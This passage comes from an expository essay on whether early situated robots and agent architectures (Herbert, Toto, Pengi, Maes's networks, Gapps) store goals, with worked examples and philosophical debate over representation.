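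Connell imposed two restrictions that make Herbert a cleaner test than Allen. No part of the program could retain information for longer than three seconds, and no behavior could send a message to another. Each behavior read the sensors and sent its output to a network that resolved conflicts by fixed priority and drove the motors. Since a trip home takes longer than three seconds, the program could not keep an intention to go home in memory for the whole trip.

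The parts still had to work in the right order. They managed it because each one changed something that another could sense:

| What Herbert senses | What it does | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| A can-like shape in the laser image | Drives until the arm is lined up with the can | The wheels are still |
| No turning at the wheels | Begins to search with the arm | The fingers are on either side of the can |
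| A broken infrared beam between the fingers | Closes the hand | The can is in the hand |
| A completed grasp | Pulls the arm back | The can is off the desk |
| The distance between the fingers | Uses the homeward rules at doors | Herbert is on its way back |

Herbert's first handover, from the can finder to the arm, is the clearest example. The can finder parked the robot, and the arm behaviors, which monitored the wheel sensors, started the arm's search when the wheels stopped turning. In an ordinary program, the can finder would instead notify the arm controller that a can was ready. Brooks calls Herbert's method using the world as a communication medium.

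Herbert had no map, so it needed a second trick to get home. It followed walls, went through doorways and used simple rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". The distance between its fingers determined which rules it used. For example, home might be at the west end of a corridor, with Herbert coming out of an office on the south side, heading north. It should then turn left toward home if it is holding a can, or right to keep searching if its hand is empty. The door and the compass reading are the same in both cases, so the choice has to depend on its fingers.

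The fingers thus did what the intention stack did for the BDI robot, which was to preserve a decision while circumstances changed. The can held them apart all the way home, and the difference lasted for as long as the grip did. (Whether the fingers then *represent* the goal is a question on which people disagree.)

Brooks mentions that when a person put a can in Herbert's hand, the can broke the beam, the hand closed and the arm pulled back, just as if the robot had found the can itself. Herbert's rules for doors depended on whether its fingers were closed, so it would have turned toward home at the next door. The BDI robot with procedural goals needed a special test for success to handle being given a can, but Herbert didn't because it had no plan in progress.

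Brooks credits this to the robot's lack of expectations about what comes next. The same opportunism let the arm cope with many different cluttered desks.

It also makes Herbert's purpose less definite than the phrase "collecting soda cans" suggests. Anything that broke the beam triggered the grasp, so if someone had held out a paper cup of about the same width, Herbert would presumably have taken that home too. Only the laser-based can finder was specific to cans, and handing Herbert an object bypassed it.

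### What Herbert achieved

Brooks reports separate results for Herbert's individual abilities. The robot used its laser to find cans in rooms in some tens of trials, picked up cans more than 100 times, and navigated reliably through many hours of runs. In one final demonstration, it combined these abilities to find a can, pick it up and bring it back.

There was only one such run, partly because of the hardware. Herbert's chips worked loose from their sockets, on average after no more than 15 minutes. If they came loose at random, a ten-minute trip would have had at best about an even chance of finishing before a chip came loose. This mechanical fault kept Connell from showing that the control scheme could deliver cans repeatedly, but it is not an objection to the scheme itself.

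Herbert's parts had a good record of purposive competence. The evidence is most limited for the transitions between them, such as the change from picking up a can to carrying it home, where a stored goal would have been most useful. One complete run shows that the transitions could work, but not how often they would have failed.

The setting counts in Herbert's favor. Shakey had worked among painted blocks on an evenly lit floor. Brooks wanted his robots to work in ordinary offices, and to work just as well when visitors or cleaners walked through, when someone moved the furniture, and when the robots' sensors drifted out of adjustment. He reports that people unconnected with the research wandered freely through the test areas.

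### What Brooks concluded about goals

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) divides a robot into "activity producers" that run in parallel and interact directly with the world. He argues that each of these layers has a purpose implicit in what it does. Each has its own access to the sensors, so it can keep checking whether the conditions for its activity hold and act when they do. No process has to search a set of represented goals for the most appropriate one.

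This resembles a BDI system more than it may seem to. A BDI plan also has a precondition, but the interpreter checks it against stored beliefs, and only when some event has made the plan worth considering. Brooks's layers all check their preconditions against the sensors at the same time, and the wiring determines which layer controls the motors.

Someone at MIT designed that wiring, deciding that avoiding a collision takes priority over following a wall, and which way a robot holding a can should turn at a door. Collecting cans was Connell's goal when he designed the rules, and the finished robot contained the rules but not the goal. A BDI programmer does something similar when writing a plan library, as with the fuel-saving flight paths in OASIS, but Herbert's designer did much more of the work in advance.

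Brooks cautions that Herbert looked as if it was planning routes and building maps but was doing neither. He describes such a robot as a collection of competing behaviors to which an observer attributes a coherent pattern. "There is no central purposeful locus of control," he writes. This is a good reason not to infer a stored goal from purposeful behavior. Herbert's behavior also doesn't show that a person or a dog fetching something lacks a stored goal, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior.

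His position also challenges Bratman's case for intentions, which started from the slowness of deliberation. When Brooks's group gives a robot more abilities, the network tends to become broader rather than deeper. A signal still passes through only a few machines between sensor and motor, however many others are running in parallel, so the added abilities do not slow the robot down. Such a robot has little use for a filter on its options. But Bratman also argued that people need plans to coordinate their activities over time, as when someone arranges the rest of the day around an afternoon meeting. Fast circuits do not help with this kind of coordination, which Herbert did not have to do.

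By 1991 Brooks had come to accept that such robots could have goals in some sense. *New Approaches to Robotics* reports that recent work had demonstrated plans and goals without the traditional central representations. He had in mind robots like Toto, which could go to a chosen landmark on a map it had built itself. He still rejected explicit goals that some other process reads.

### Pengi and the bee

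Philip Agre and David Chapman reached similar conclusions at about the same time with their program Pengi (1987). It plays a video game in which a penguin runs from bees through a maze of ice blocks and can kill a bee by kicking a block at it. Agre and Chapman thought that people spend most of an ordinary day on routine activity in a changing but fairly harmless world, and rather little of it solving problems or planning. Their program consists of circuits whose output depends on the current input, plus a little timing circuitry.

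A planner like Shakey's would give every bee a name, such as Bee-27, and keep track of where each one was. Pengi instead has an entry for the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now. If one bee stops chasing the penguin and another starts, the entry applies to the new bee without being updated. As Brooks points out, whether this is the same bee that was chasing the penguin two minutes ago makes no difference to what the penguin should do.

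Agre and Chapman's way of describing things reduces the need for a stored goal because it puts some of the program's purpose in the categories the program uses for seeing. The entry picks out a bee by how it affects the penguin's survival, so when the circuits detect the right bee, the penguin already has a reason to run.

Pengi adds to the evidence from Herbert because the game has many moving objects, and the same object can be a threat one moment and irrelevant the next. But a program playing a video game doesn't have to cope with faulty sensors, as robots do. Ian Horswill and Brooks got a comparable result on a real robot that followed moving objects by sight. One of its two visual routines tracked a patch in the image but often lost it, and the other detected motion but was very noisy whenever the robot itself moved. By switching routines when one failed, the robot reliably followed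 a trash can on a string, a toy car and a pink plastic flamingo. Brooks says the program contains no notion of an identifiable object.

### Enough for the task, but necessary for none

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks writes that neither side can assume its own way of organizing a machine is necessary for intelligence. For now, he argues, researchers can show only that an approach is sufficient to produce something interesting.

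Even so, if a robot can fetch cans without a stored goal, then fetching cans does not require one. Herbert supports this conclusion, though with only a single full run, and Squirt and the toy cars support similar conclusions for simpler ends. None of these robots shows that a stored goal would have been useless to it, or that a machine could do without one if people kept changing what they wanted it to do.

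Brooks himself thought his approach could eventually account for human intelligence as well, and he called this "an empirical question". He denied that he was exaggerating for effect or that he secretly favored a mixture of the two approaches. In 1991 he said that nobody could yet show that either approach would scale up to arbitrarily complex systems. His 1990 list of unsolved problems included how to get more than about a dozen behaviors to work together productively.

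Brooks is optimistic partly because of the timeline of evolution. By the dates he gives, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish only about 550 million years ago, whereas writing is less than 5,000 years old. He infers that moving around and sensing the world are the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reasoning are rather simple once a creature can do both. He also considers the opposite reading, that symbols were the crucial invention because progress was so fast after they appeared. He replies that robots based on symbols had performed worse than robots built from the senses up. That was a fair comment on the robots of 1990, but it does not settle what symbols added once evolution had produced them, which could have included stored goals.

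People who heard Brooks lecture often told him that his robots would do the wrong thing if somebody changed their surroundings in some particular way. He thought many such challenges came from "puzzlitis", his name for the bad habit of testing a system on the most obscure case one can find. Obscure cases seldom come up in practice, and a robot that can handle them all is more complicated and therefore less robust. This is sensible engineering advice, and Brooks did expect his robots to survive the changes that offices really undergo. But changing the surroundings also shows an observer which end a robot is pursuing, as the paper cup would have done with Herbert. An observer who tests only likely changes learns how well the robot does its job, but less about its purpose.

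## Intermediate positions: goals spread through a network or compiled away

A BDI agent keeps its goals on a stack, while Herbert kept none. Around 1990 several researchers, some of them close to Brooks, developed approaches between these two. Maja Mataric's robot Toto held a destination as activity in a network of small circuits. Pattie Maes, also at MIT, let goals of different strengths compete for control of an agent. Rosenschein and Kaelbling wrote goals in a formal language and used a compiler to turn them into circuits that contained no goal expressions.

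### Toto's map

Toto, a robot with sonar, wandered through offices by following walls and furniture. One layer detected landmarks, such as corridors and clear stretches of wall, and signaled the map layer when the evidence for one was strong enough. The map layer consisted of many identical small networks of finite state machines. When Toto reached a new landmark, the unused networks selected one among themselves to represent it, and that network linked itself to the networks for neighboring places. Toto could learn a map despite its fixed wiring because Mataric had supplied blank nodes and a switching network to connect them.

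The nodes also tracked Toto's position by comparing the landmark detector's output with predictions that they passed to one another, and they used a rough position estimate from the compass as a check. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer excited the node for the destination. The excitation spread along the links and added up the length of the path. When it reached the node for Toto's current landmark, it supplied the direction of the shortest route.

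Suppose Toto has mapped five landmarks, with these passages between them (the distances are invented):

```
A – B   4 m   B is east of A
B – C   5 m   C is east of B
B – D   3 m   D is north of B
D – E   4 m   E is east of D
C – E   6 m   leaves C to the north and winds around some desks
```

Toto is at A, and a higher layer excites E. The excitation reaches D after 4 meters and C after 6. It then arrives at B twice, with a total of 7 meters through D and 11 through C, and B uses the shorter one. Every node ends up with a distance and a direction:

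| Node | Distance to E | Direction to travel |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 m | East, to B |
| B | 7 m | North, to D |
| C | 6 m | North, to E |
| D | 4 m | East, to E |
| E | 0 m | None |

Toto drives east to B, turns north to D and continues to E. If somebody picks it up on the way and puts it down at C, it has no plan that needs repairing. Once the network registers that Toto is at C, the excitation there already directs it north.

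A higher layer can also excite two destinations at once, and Toto then heads for the nearer one. If C and E are both excited, Toto turns east at B instead of north, because C is 9 meters from A and E is 11. When the higher layer stops exciting C, Toto goes on to E, without anyone having specified the order. But Toto goes to the nearer place first even if the farther one is urgent.

Brooks presents Toto as proof that systems of this kind can make predictions and have plans and goals without central, manipulable or symbolic representations. Toto supports this claim, because no planner inspects its map and the same circuits store the map and find the route. But the excitation at E is an explicit goal representation by the definition given earlier, because it stands for being at E, it is separate from the node's record of the landmark, and other nodes use it to steer the robot. Toto shows that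 such a representation can be a signal in a circuit, but it doesn't show that a robot can navigate to a chosen place without one.

Toto's map is also limited to one kind of goal, being at a known landmark, and the decision to go to E comes from outside the map.

### Goals that compete for control

Maes wanted a mechanism for choosing among many kinds of action. In *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989), an agent is a collection of "competence modules", each able to do one thing, such as picking up a board. She titled a 1990 paper *Situated Agents Can Have Goals*. In *Adaptive Action Selection*, Maes (1991) describes traditional planners as slow and driven entirely by goals. She describes reactive systems as driven entirely by sensor data, with no notion of goals and no ability to anticipate what an action will lead to.

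Each module in her network, like a STRIPS action, has a list of conditions that must hold before it can run, and lists of the facts it should make true and false. These lists determine which modules link to which others, but no planner searches through them. Each module also has an activation level, a number that changes as the modules excite and inhibit one another. The agent has a set of goals, each with a strength that can change over time. In one of her examples, the agent has the goals of sanding a board, with strength 40, and spray-painting itself, with strength 90.

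In a simplified form, each module's activation changes like this at every step:

```
new activation = old activation
  + φ × 10 for each of its conditions that is now true
  + γ × the strength of each goal it would achieve
  + φ × the activation of each runnable module that would
        make one of its conditions true
  + γ × the activation of each blocked module that it
        would help to unblock
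  − δ × the strength of each achieved goal it would undo
  − δ × the activation of each module whose true
        conditions it would undo
```

Here φ is the weight on the current situation, γ the weight on goals and δ the weight on conflicts. The 10 is an arbitrary amount of activation for a true condition. A decay rule then keeps the total activation within bounds. Among the modules that have all their conditions met and have passed a threshold, the agent runs the one with the highest activation and resets its activation to zero. If no module qualifies, the agent goes through another step.

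In a numerical example, the can robot is next to a can, with its hand empty, while a person walks past. Its only goal, with strength 10, is to have the can at home. PICK-UP-CAN has two conditions, both true. CARRY-HOME would achieve the goal, but its one condition, a can in the hand, is false. FOLLOW-PERSON has three conditions, all true, but achieves no goal. φ is 0.2, the threshold is 10, and all three modules start at zero. The example leaves out decay and inhibition.

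| Module | γ = 0.2, step 1 | γ = 0.2, step 2 | γ = 0.8, step 1 | γ = 0.8, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICK-UP-CAN | 4 | 8.4 | 4 | 14.4 |
| FOLLOW-PERSON | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| CARRY-HOME (blocked) | 2 | 4.8 | 8 | 16.8 |

With the low weight on goals, the robot follows the person. With the high weight, CARRY-HOME receives 8 units of activation from the goal in the first step. It cannot run yet, so in the second step it passes 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to PICK-UP-CAN, which then has 14.4, more than FOLLOW-PERSON's 12. The robot picks up the can even though doing so does not itself achieve the goal. CARRY-HOME can then run, and it already has the most activation.

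The robot's choice also depends on the strength of the goal and on the threshold. If the goal's strength falls from 10 to 5 while γ stays at 0.8, PICK-UP-CAN reaches only 11.2 and the robot follows the person again. If the threshold were 5, FOLLOW-PERSON would run after the first step, before any activation from the goal had reached PICK-UP-CAN. Maes describes the threshold as a way to trade speed for thoughtfulness.

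This network stores its goal explicitly, as an item with a number attached, but it does not store a plan. No part of it records that the robot should pick up the can and then carry it home. Maes points out in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* that no single module chooses the action. In BDI terms, the network stores desires but not intentions, whereas Rao and Georgeff thought intentions were the part a system had to store. Activation left over from earlier steps partly serves as an intention, because it favors whatever the agent was already working toward. Maes includes a parameter to control this inertia and recommends more inertia when an agent's sensors are unreliable.

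However, inertia is a poor substitute for a record of what the agent has tried, such as the record of failed plans that a dMARS agent keeps. Rhodes (1995), in *Pronomes in Behavior Nets*, extended the networks to more complicated tasks and found that they coped badly when an action failed. With a lot of inertia, the agent would often repeat the failed action forever, and with less, it often wavered between two ways of reaching the goal. Rhodes attributes both faults to the lack of memory of which modules had run and whether they had worked. This hardly mattered in short tasks, but in a chain of five or ten steps the failed module had time to regain its activation.

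Rhodes also had to work around the networks' lack of variables. A module for "get the nearest object" works when any object will do. But a robot with 50 tools has to tell a hammer from a screwdriver, so it needs a separate module for each action on each tool. Three actions (finding a tool, getting within reach of it and grasping it) would take 150 modules. Rhodes added a memory slot for the tool the agent is attending to. Fifty modules can each put one tool in the slot, and three general modules can act on whatever is there, for a total of 53. The slot works much like the C that stands for any can in a BDI plan.

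The weights were also a problem, because Maes had set them by trial and error, which she found very difficult in some cases, and they did not adapt when the task or the environment changed. She therefore built a second network of the same kind, whose modules monitored the first network's behavior and adjusted its weights while it ran. This second network had its own goals for how well the first should perform.

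### What a circuit can know

Rosenschein and Kaelbling took the goals out of the running machine but still described it in terms of knowledge and goals. Their theory of situated automata begins by defining information without mentioning symbols. In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, they write K(x, p) to mean that a variable x in the machine carries the information that p. This holds if p is true in every possible state of the world in which x has its present value.

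A robot like Herbert might have a wire that carries a 1 when something breaks the beam between its fingers. In an office where only soda cans get between the fingers, a 1 carries the information that a can is there. If people start using paper cups, a 1 carries only the information that a can or a cup is there, although the robot hasn't changed. The knowledge attributed to the wire therefore depends on how its values correspond to the world. A designer can prove claims about this knowledge if the designer's description of the world is right.

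The definition of a goal builds on this one:

```
G(x, p)  means  K(x, p → N)
```

N, for "Nirvana", is a single, fixed top-level goal. A variable has the goal p if it carries the information that p would bring N about. Suppose N is that the can is at home, and x is a wire that is on only when the robot is holding the can. When x is on, the can must be at home if the robot is, so x has the goal that the robot be at home. When the robot's hand is empty, the robot could be at home without the can, so x does not have this goal.

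Subgoals follow in one step, because if x carries the information that p implies q and that q implies N, it also carries the information that p implies N. Kaelbling and Rosenschein connect this with commitment, using the example of a hungry agent with a sandwich in the right drawer and an apple in the left. One variable in the agent carries both facts. A second variable, computed from the first, keeps only the fact about the sandwich. The second variable has lost the information that opening the left drawer would produce food, which can also be described as a commitment to opening the right one. They call forgetting and commitment "two sides of the same coin". Bratman's intentions also work partly by keeping other options out of consideration.

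This definition of a goal is very permissive. Kaelbling and Rosenschein concede that a contradiction always counts as a goal, because it implies everything. Similarly, if having the can at home is a goal, then so is having the can at home with the building on fire, because the second condition implies the first. The definition also doesn't require x to have any effect on the robot, so a wire connected only to a sensor could have goals in this sense, though it would not be an explicit goal representation. The designer supplies N, and someone who chose a different N could attribute different goals to the same wires.

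So the circuit does aim at something, though only in a limited sense. Given a choice of N, statements about its goals are true or false of the machine and its surroundings, unlike statements about the goals of Shoham's cooperative light switch. They describe what a state of the circuit implies about the goal but not whether the circuit acts on it, and it is the compiler that connects the goal to action.

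### Gapps: from goals to wires

In *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988), a language called Gapps gives the designer three basic kinds of goal. The goal do(a) is to perform action a now, ach(p) is to make p true as soon as possible, and maint(p) is to keep p true once it is true. The designer writes a top-level goal and a set of rules that reduce goals to simpler ones. For the task of being at home with a can, the rules might look like this, in simplified notation:

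```
ach(home with can) → if holding can: ach(at home)
                     otherwise: ach(holding can)
ach(at home)       → if at home: do(stop)
                     if facing home: do(go forward)
                     otherwise: do(turn)
ach(holding can)   → if can between fingers: do(close hand)
                     otherwise: do(search)
```

The compiler starts from the top-level goal and applies the rules until only actions are left, collecting the conditions along the way:

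```
holding can, at home                        stop
holding can, not at home, facing home       go forward
holding can, not at home, not facing home   turn
not holding can, can between fingers        close hand
not holding can, no can between fingers     search
```

The compiler then turns this list into a circuit that outputs the action beside the first true condition. The circuit doesn't contain the expression ach(home with can), and "at home" remains only as a test of the robot's current position. The circuit resembles Herbert, whose rules for doors also depended on whether it was holding something. Connell worked out Herbert's rules by hand, while here the compiler derives the rules from a goal that someone wrote down.

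Kaelbling divides the machine into a perception component, which holds all the memory, and an action component. The compiled action circuit has no state, so it cannot preserve a decision from one moment to the next. Anything the robot must remember, such as a can it saw before a filing cabinet blocked the view, has to reach the circuit as information about the world. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, describe a companion language, Ruler, for building the perception component. The designer describes how the world behaves and which conditions to track, and the compiler produces a circuit that updates its record of those conditions in a fixed time on every clock cycle. Rosenschein and Kaelbling had tried Ruler only on several small examples.

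Kaelbling proved that whenever a program compiled by Gapps specifies an action, that action "leads to" the goal. For a goal of achievement, this guarantee is weak, because the action need only be consistent with the goal's coming true eventually. A robot that turned in circles all morning could satisfy this definition, since it might still deliver the can in the afternoon. Kaelbling admits that the definition may seem too weak, and explains that there seemed to be no good way to define progress for every task. A designer can supply a stricter definition for a particular task. The program may also have no action for some situations, in which case the circuit outputs an error signal.

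Gapps can nevertheless produce behavior that looks like deliberation about priorities. In one of Kaelbling's examples, a robot that can push blocks and talk has three goals, in order of importance: not to crash, to get a block into room 3, and not to bother people. Normally it pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot cannot get behind it without hitting a wall, so it gives up the least important goal and asks someone to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing. The compiler has worked through the priorities in advance, and the robot performs the action paired with the first condition that is true, though an observer would probably conclude that it had weighed politeness against the task. Kaelbling and Rosenschein compare such programs to what Marcel Schoppers called universal plans, which specify an action for every situation.

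To let people give the robot new goals while it is running, Kaelbling compiles in a standing goal of following orders. When a request comes in, the circuit classifies it as an order to move or to stop and extracts the destination if there is one. This works only for the kinds of order that the designer has written rules for. It also brings back represented goals, which the compiler had removed, because although the standing goal is set at design time, each order is a piece of data that stands for an end and that the circuit uses to choose its actions. Kaelbling reports that Gapps proved very useful for writing navigation programs for SRI's mobile robot, a task in which people are likely to want to change the destination.

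### Where the goal is kept

| Design | Where the goal is written | Can it change while the machine runs? | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto | In the node for the destination, as excitation | Yes, to any landmark on the map | The other nodes, which pass the excitation on to the node for Toto's current place |
| Maes's network | In a list of goals with strengths | Yes, both the goals and their strengths | The modules that would achieve or undo the goal |
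| Gapps, fixed goals | In the designer's program | No, the designer has to recompile | The compiler |
| Gapps, orders | In the request the robot receives | Yes, within the kinds of order the designer provided for | The part of the circuit that handles orders |

How easily someone can change a machine's purpose depends on more than whether the running machine stores it. Suppose again that the office switches from soda cans to paper cups, and that the robot can recognize cups. A user of Maes's network can quickly add the goal of having a cup at home, but it will have no effect until someone writes modules for picking up and carrying cups, because the existing modules have no variables. Gapps rules can have variables that the compiler fills in. If the designer wrote the rules for any object, changing "can" to "cup" in the top-level goal and recompiling is enough. That is about as easy as changing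 Shakey's formula, even though the running robot contains no formula. But it requires the program and the compiler, so an office worker standing next to the robot cannot do it unless the designer included cups among the orders the robot accepts.

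## Do these robots lack goals, or only goals written as symbols?

Toto's excited node is a represented goal by the definition used so far, although Brooks offers the robot as proof that goals need no symbolic representation. Two engineers could agree about every detail of Toto's wiring and still disagree about whether the robot represents its destination. They would disagree partly about what "represent" means and partly about what a machine needs in order to have a purpose.

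### Goals in the eye of the observer

Brooks says his robots have no variables to fill in, no rules to select by pattern matching and no choices to make, because the state of the world largely determines what they do. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller 2007) quotes his remark that the most one can say is that one process passes a number to another. On this view, the goal belongs to an observer's description of the robot.

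Rapaport (2003) equates this view with Dennett's "intentional stance" in *Brooks*, a page of teaching notes. Dennett and Brooks begin from the same observation, but Brooks concludes that the robot contains no such goal. Dennett thinks that a system has a goal if crediting it with that goal reliably predicts its behavior, whatever its internal format.

Dennett describes a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate, and useful to an opponent, but nothing in the program stated that aim. The habit came from many other rules working together. By Dennett's standard, Herbert wants to bring things home in much the same way. It is less clear that Herbert wants *cans*, because anyone who predicted its behavior on that basis would be wrong if someone handed it a paper cup.

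The philosopher Jerry Fodor would disagree, because he held that a goal can cause an act only if some state inside the system represents the goal. On his view, the chess program tends to bring its queen out but does not have the goal of doing so. Fodor allowed the rules of a mental process to be built in without being represented, provided that the beliefs and desires they operate on are separate states. Herbert's rules for doors could therefore stay in its wiring, but they would have to operate on a state that represents having a can at home, which Herbert lacks.

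Fred Dretske also required that the *content* of the state help explain the movement. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the glass would have shattered whatever the word she was singing meant. In a thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch. An engineer connected the strip to the furnace because it indicates temperature, so its meaning helps explain what the thermostat does through the engineer's choice. Dretske thought that a state's meaning could explain a system's own behavior when learning had put the state in control of that behavior because of what the state indicated.

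By this standard, Herbert has no goals of its own because Connell chose its rules, and neither does a BDI agent that runs somebody else's plan library. But the standard concerns how a robot got its rules as well as how they work, so a second Herbert that had learned its door rules by trial and error might meet it, even if the two robots behaved identically.

### Were they symbol systems all along?

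In *Situated Action* (1993), Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued that the robots supposed to refute the symbolic approach to AI were examples of it. Simon had helped to found that approach. They defined a symbol as a pattern that denotes something and that a system can compare with other patterns. A pattern denotes an object if the system can use the pattern to get access to the object, so as to affect the object or be affected by it.

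This definition is broad, and Brooks's robots meet it easily. Allen converts sonar echoes into numbers, processes them and converts the results into motor commands, so Vera and Simon call such robots "orthodox symbol systems". They say the same of Pengi. Its entry for whichever bee is chasing it can refer to different bees, just as the pronoun "she" can refer to different women and still be a symbol.

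They also show that a symbolic program can work without an elaborate plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move a pile of disks from peg A to peg C, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A program can solve it by keeping a stack of goals and never checking the pegs. But if someone moves a disk while the program is running, the program is in "deep and incurable trouble".

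Their other program looks at the pegs. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on C and tries to move it there. If other disks are in the way, it tries to move the largest of those to the spare peg, and so on until it finds a disk it can move. Then it looks again. With three disks, numbered from small to large, it goes like this:

```
Peg A     Peg B    Peg C     Wants on C   In the way    Move
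3 2 1     –        –         3            2, then 1     1 to C
3 2       –        1         3            2             2 to B
3         2        1         3            1             1 to B
3         2 1      –         3            –             3 to C
–         2 1      3         2            1             1 to A
1         2        3         2            –             2 to C
1         –        3 2       1            –             1 to C
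```

If someone moves disk 1 halfway through, the program works from the new arrangement. People new to the puzzle often play this way too, and shift toward the stack of goals as they improve. Vera and Simon conclude that symbolic programs can respond to the world in the way their critics wanted, and the example establishes that. But although the looking program has no stack, it still has a slot for its current goal, such as moving disk 2 to peg B, and its rules refer to the peg where all the disks should end up.

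They make the stronger claim that action cannot be purposive without some internal representation of goals and of how they relate to the situation and to action. If that is right, Herbert must contain such a representation. The beam between its fingers represents an object there, and a motor command represents a turn, but no signal in Herbert represents a can at home. One could say that all the door rules together represent it. But then no robot could be a counterexample to the claim, because any robot that brought cans home would count as representing the goal simply by having rules that worked.

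### The replies

Philip Agre, one of Pengi's two designers, replied in the same journal. In *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993), he accused Vera and Simon of putting a symbolic gloss on whatever they discussed. He complained that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right" (quoted in *Symbols and Situations*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter on the exchange).

Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, made the same objection: if Brooks's robots are symbol systems, then so are vending machines, cats and people, and the term is of little use to anyone designing a robot. He also thought that this broad use of the term blurred the distinction between a designer's interpretation of a structure in a robot and what the robot does with it, which may differ. Similarly, a biologist can treat DNA as a code that contains information about an animal, but the animal doesn't read its own DNA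 as meaning anything.

Some on the symbolic side also disputed the broad definition. According to LibreTexts, Zenon Pylyshyn thought that merely picking out an object does not give a state content, since a system can do this without representing what the object is like. Another critic, Andrew Wells, objected that a physical symbol system must by definition be able to run any program (universal computation), and that Brooks's robots cannot. His objection seems fair for a finished robot with fixed wires, but less convincing for the design in general, which could in principle support universal computation.

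Agre accepted representations but objected to the idea that their content is independent of who is using them, where and for what. In *Writing and Representation* (Agre 1988), his model for a representation is a sheet of English instructions in someone's hand, which he contrasts with a computer's data structures. Which door "Take the next door on the left" refers to depends on where the reader is standing and where they are going. Agre later complained that Vera and Simon had mistaken every departure from mentalism for a form of behaviorism. The complaint has some basis, since they do remark that the situated view looks strikingly like stimulus-response psychology.

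### Signals that describe and direct

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's category of "pushmi-pullyu" representations suits Herbert better than either "symbol" or "no representation". Millikan, who explains meaning by function, argued that many simple signals convey a fact and direct an action at once. A honeybee's dance shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them there, without any bee having to combine a belief about a place with a desire for nectar. She named the category after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

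When something breaks the beam between Herbert's fingers, the signal indicates that an object is there and makes the hand close. The distance between the fingers also indicates that Herbert has hold of something and makes it turn for home. On Millikan's account, these signals can be directive as well as descriptive, even though Herbert has no separate goal.

Separating facts from goals lets a robot use the same fact for many goals and combine many facts in pursuing one goal. Toto's map separates them. The node for landmark D helps Toto keep track of its position and shows how D connects to its neighbors, wherever Toto is headed. D becomes a destination only when its node is excited.

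The signals' meaning still depends on their function, and functions are hard to determine. Müller gives the standard example of a frog, in which a brain state represents a fly if the state's role is to help the frog survive by catching flies. He notes that it remains difficult to find a function precise enough to fix one content, and to explain how a representation could be mistaken. Both difficulties arise with Herbert. If the robot carries a cup home, one could say it has made a mistake, because Connell built the gripper to pick up cans. But the beam's function could also be to detect anything of a certain width, in which case Herbert has worked correctly. The wiring is the same either way, so the answer depends on which of Connell's intentions one considers.

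### Four tests for a represented goal

Four tests come closer to what a machine does with a goal, and an observer can carry out each of them by interfering with the machine:

- Persistence: the state remains after the cue that produced it has gone.
- Choice of means: when the machine has several ways to reach the end, the state helps to select one.
- Retargeting: someone can change the end by changing the state, leaving the machine's know-how alone.
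- Shortfall: the end can be unfulfilled, and something in the machine registers that it is.

| State | Persistence | Choice of means | Retargeting | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat's dial setting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Allen's commanded heading | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Herbert's finger separation | Depends on what the cue is | No | Only between two fixed ends | No |
| Toto's excited node | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
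| BDI intention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the kind of goal |

The thermostat meets surprisingly many of the conditions for having a goal. Its dial stays at 20 degrees after someone sets it, and anyone can turn it to 18 without touching the furnace. The switch stays closed while the room is too cold, even if the furnace breaks down. But the thermostat can respond to cold only by running the furnace. If someone leaves a window open, it can't shut the window.

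William James had used a similar contrast in 1890 to distinguish purpose from mere attraction. Iron filings drawn toward a magnet press against a card that blocks them, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, looks for a way over it.

Allen passes the same tests as the thermostat. Its heading lasts for the whole trip, a new trip puts a new heading on the same wire, and the explore layer detects from the wheels when Allen has strayed and sends a correction. Allen also gets around chairs. The push from the obstacles determines how it gets past them, and the heading only adds the same pull throughout, so Allen isn't choosing a means, though it might look that way.

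Toto passes every test. The node for E stays excited while E is far out of sonar range, as long as the higher layer keeps exciting it. When the excitation reaches the node for B along two routes, that node uses the shorter one. The higher layer can excite a different node without changing the map. Until Toto reaches its destination, the node for its current place holds a distance greater than zero.

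A robot with a BDI intention keeps it when a filing cabinet hides the desk, and goes through the lobby when furniture blocks the corridor. It can use the same plans to fetch can7 or any other can. An achieve goal also lets the robot register that it has fallen short, because the goal stays on the stack until the robot believes it has the can. A robot with a perform goal can return home without the can and not register the failure, whereas a thermostat registers when the room is colder than its setting.

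Herbert is the hardest case because the answer depends on what counts as the cue. If the cue is the sight of a can on a desk, the separation between Herbert's fingers outlasts it by the whole trip home. If the cue is the can between the fingers, the separation does not outlast it, because pulling out the can also removes the state. The first answer treats the gripped can as part of Herbert's memory, the second treats it as part of the world, and no fact about the wiring would make either answer wrong.

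At an office door, the distance between Herbert's fingers determines whether it heads home or keeps searching. The rules supply only one turn for each case, so Herbert has no choice of means here either. A person can switch Herbert between heading home and searching by giving it a can or taking one away, but to make it deliver to the kitchen, someone would have to rewrite the rules for every door on the way. The distance between the fingers is also the same whether Herbert is nearly home or going in circles. If the can slipped out, Herbert would presumably start searching again, which is sensible, but no part of it would detect that a delivery had failed.

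Toto represents a goal on every one of these tests, and Herbert doesn't clearly represent one on any of them. The answer for the thermostat and Allen depends on whether we require a choice of means, and the answer for some BDI systems depends on whether we require shortfall. The tests do not separate Brooks's school from Georgeff's, since Toto came from Brooks's laboratory and passes a test that many BDI agents can fail.

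### The rock and the marble

A skeptic could object that all this is too easy, because one can find a representation in anything. Müller borrows an example from Peter Wallis, the Weather Rock, which hangs from a tree. A sign explains that a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. The rock carries this information, but only the people who read the sign use it, and nothing in the rock behaves differently because of what its wetness indicates.

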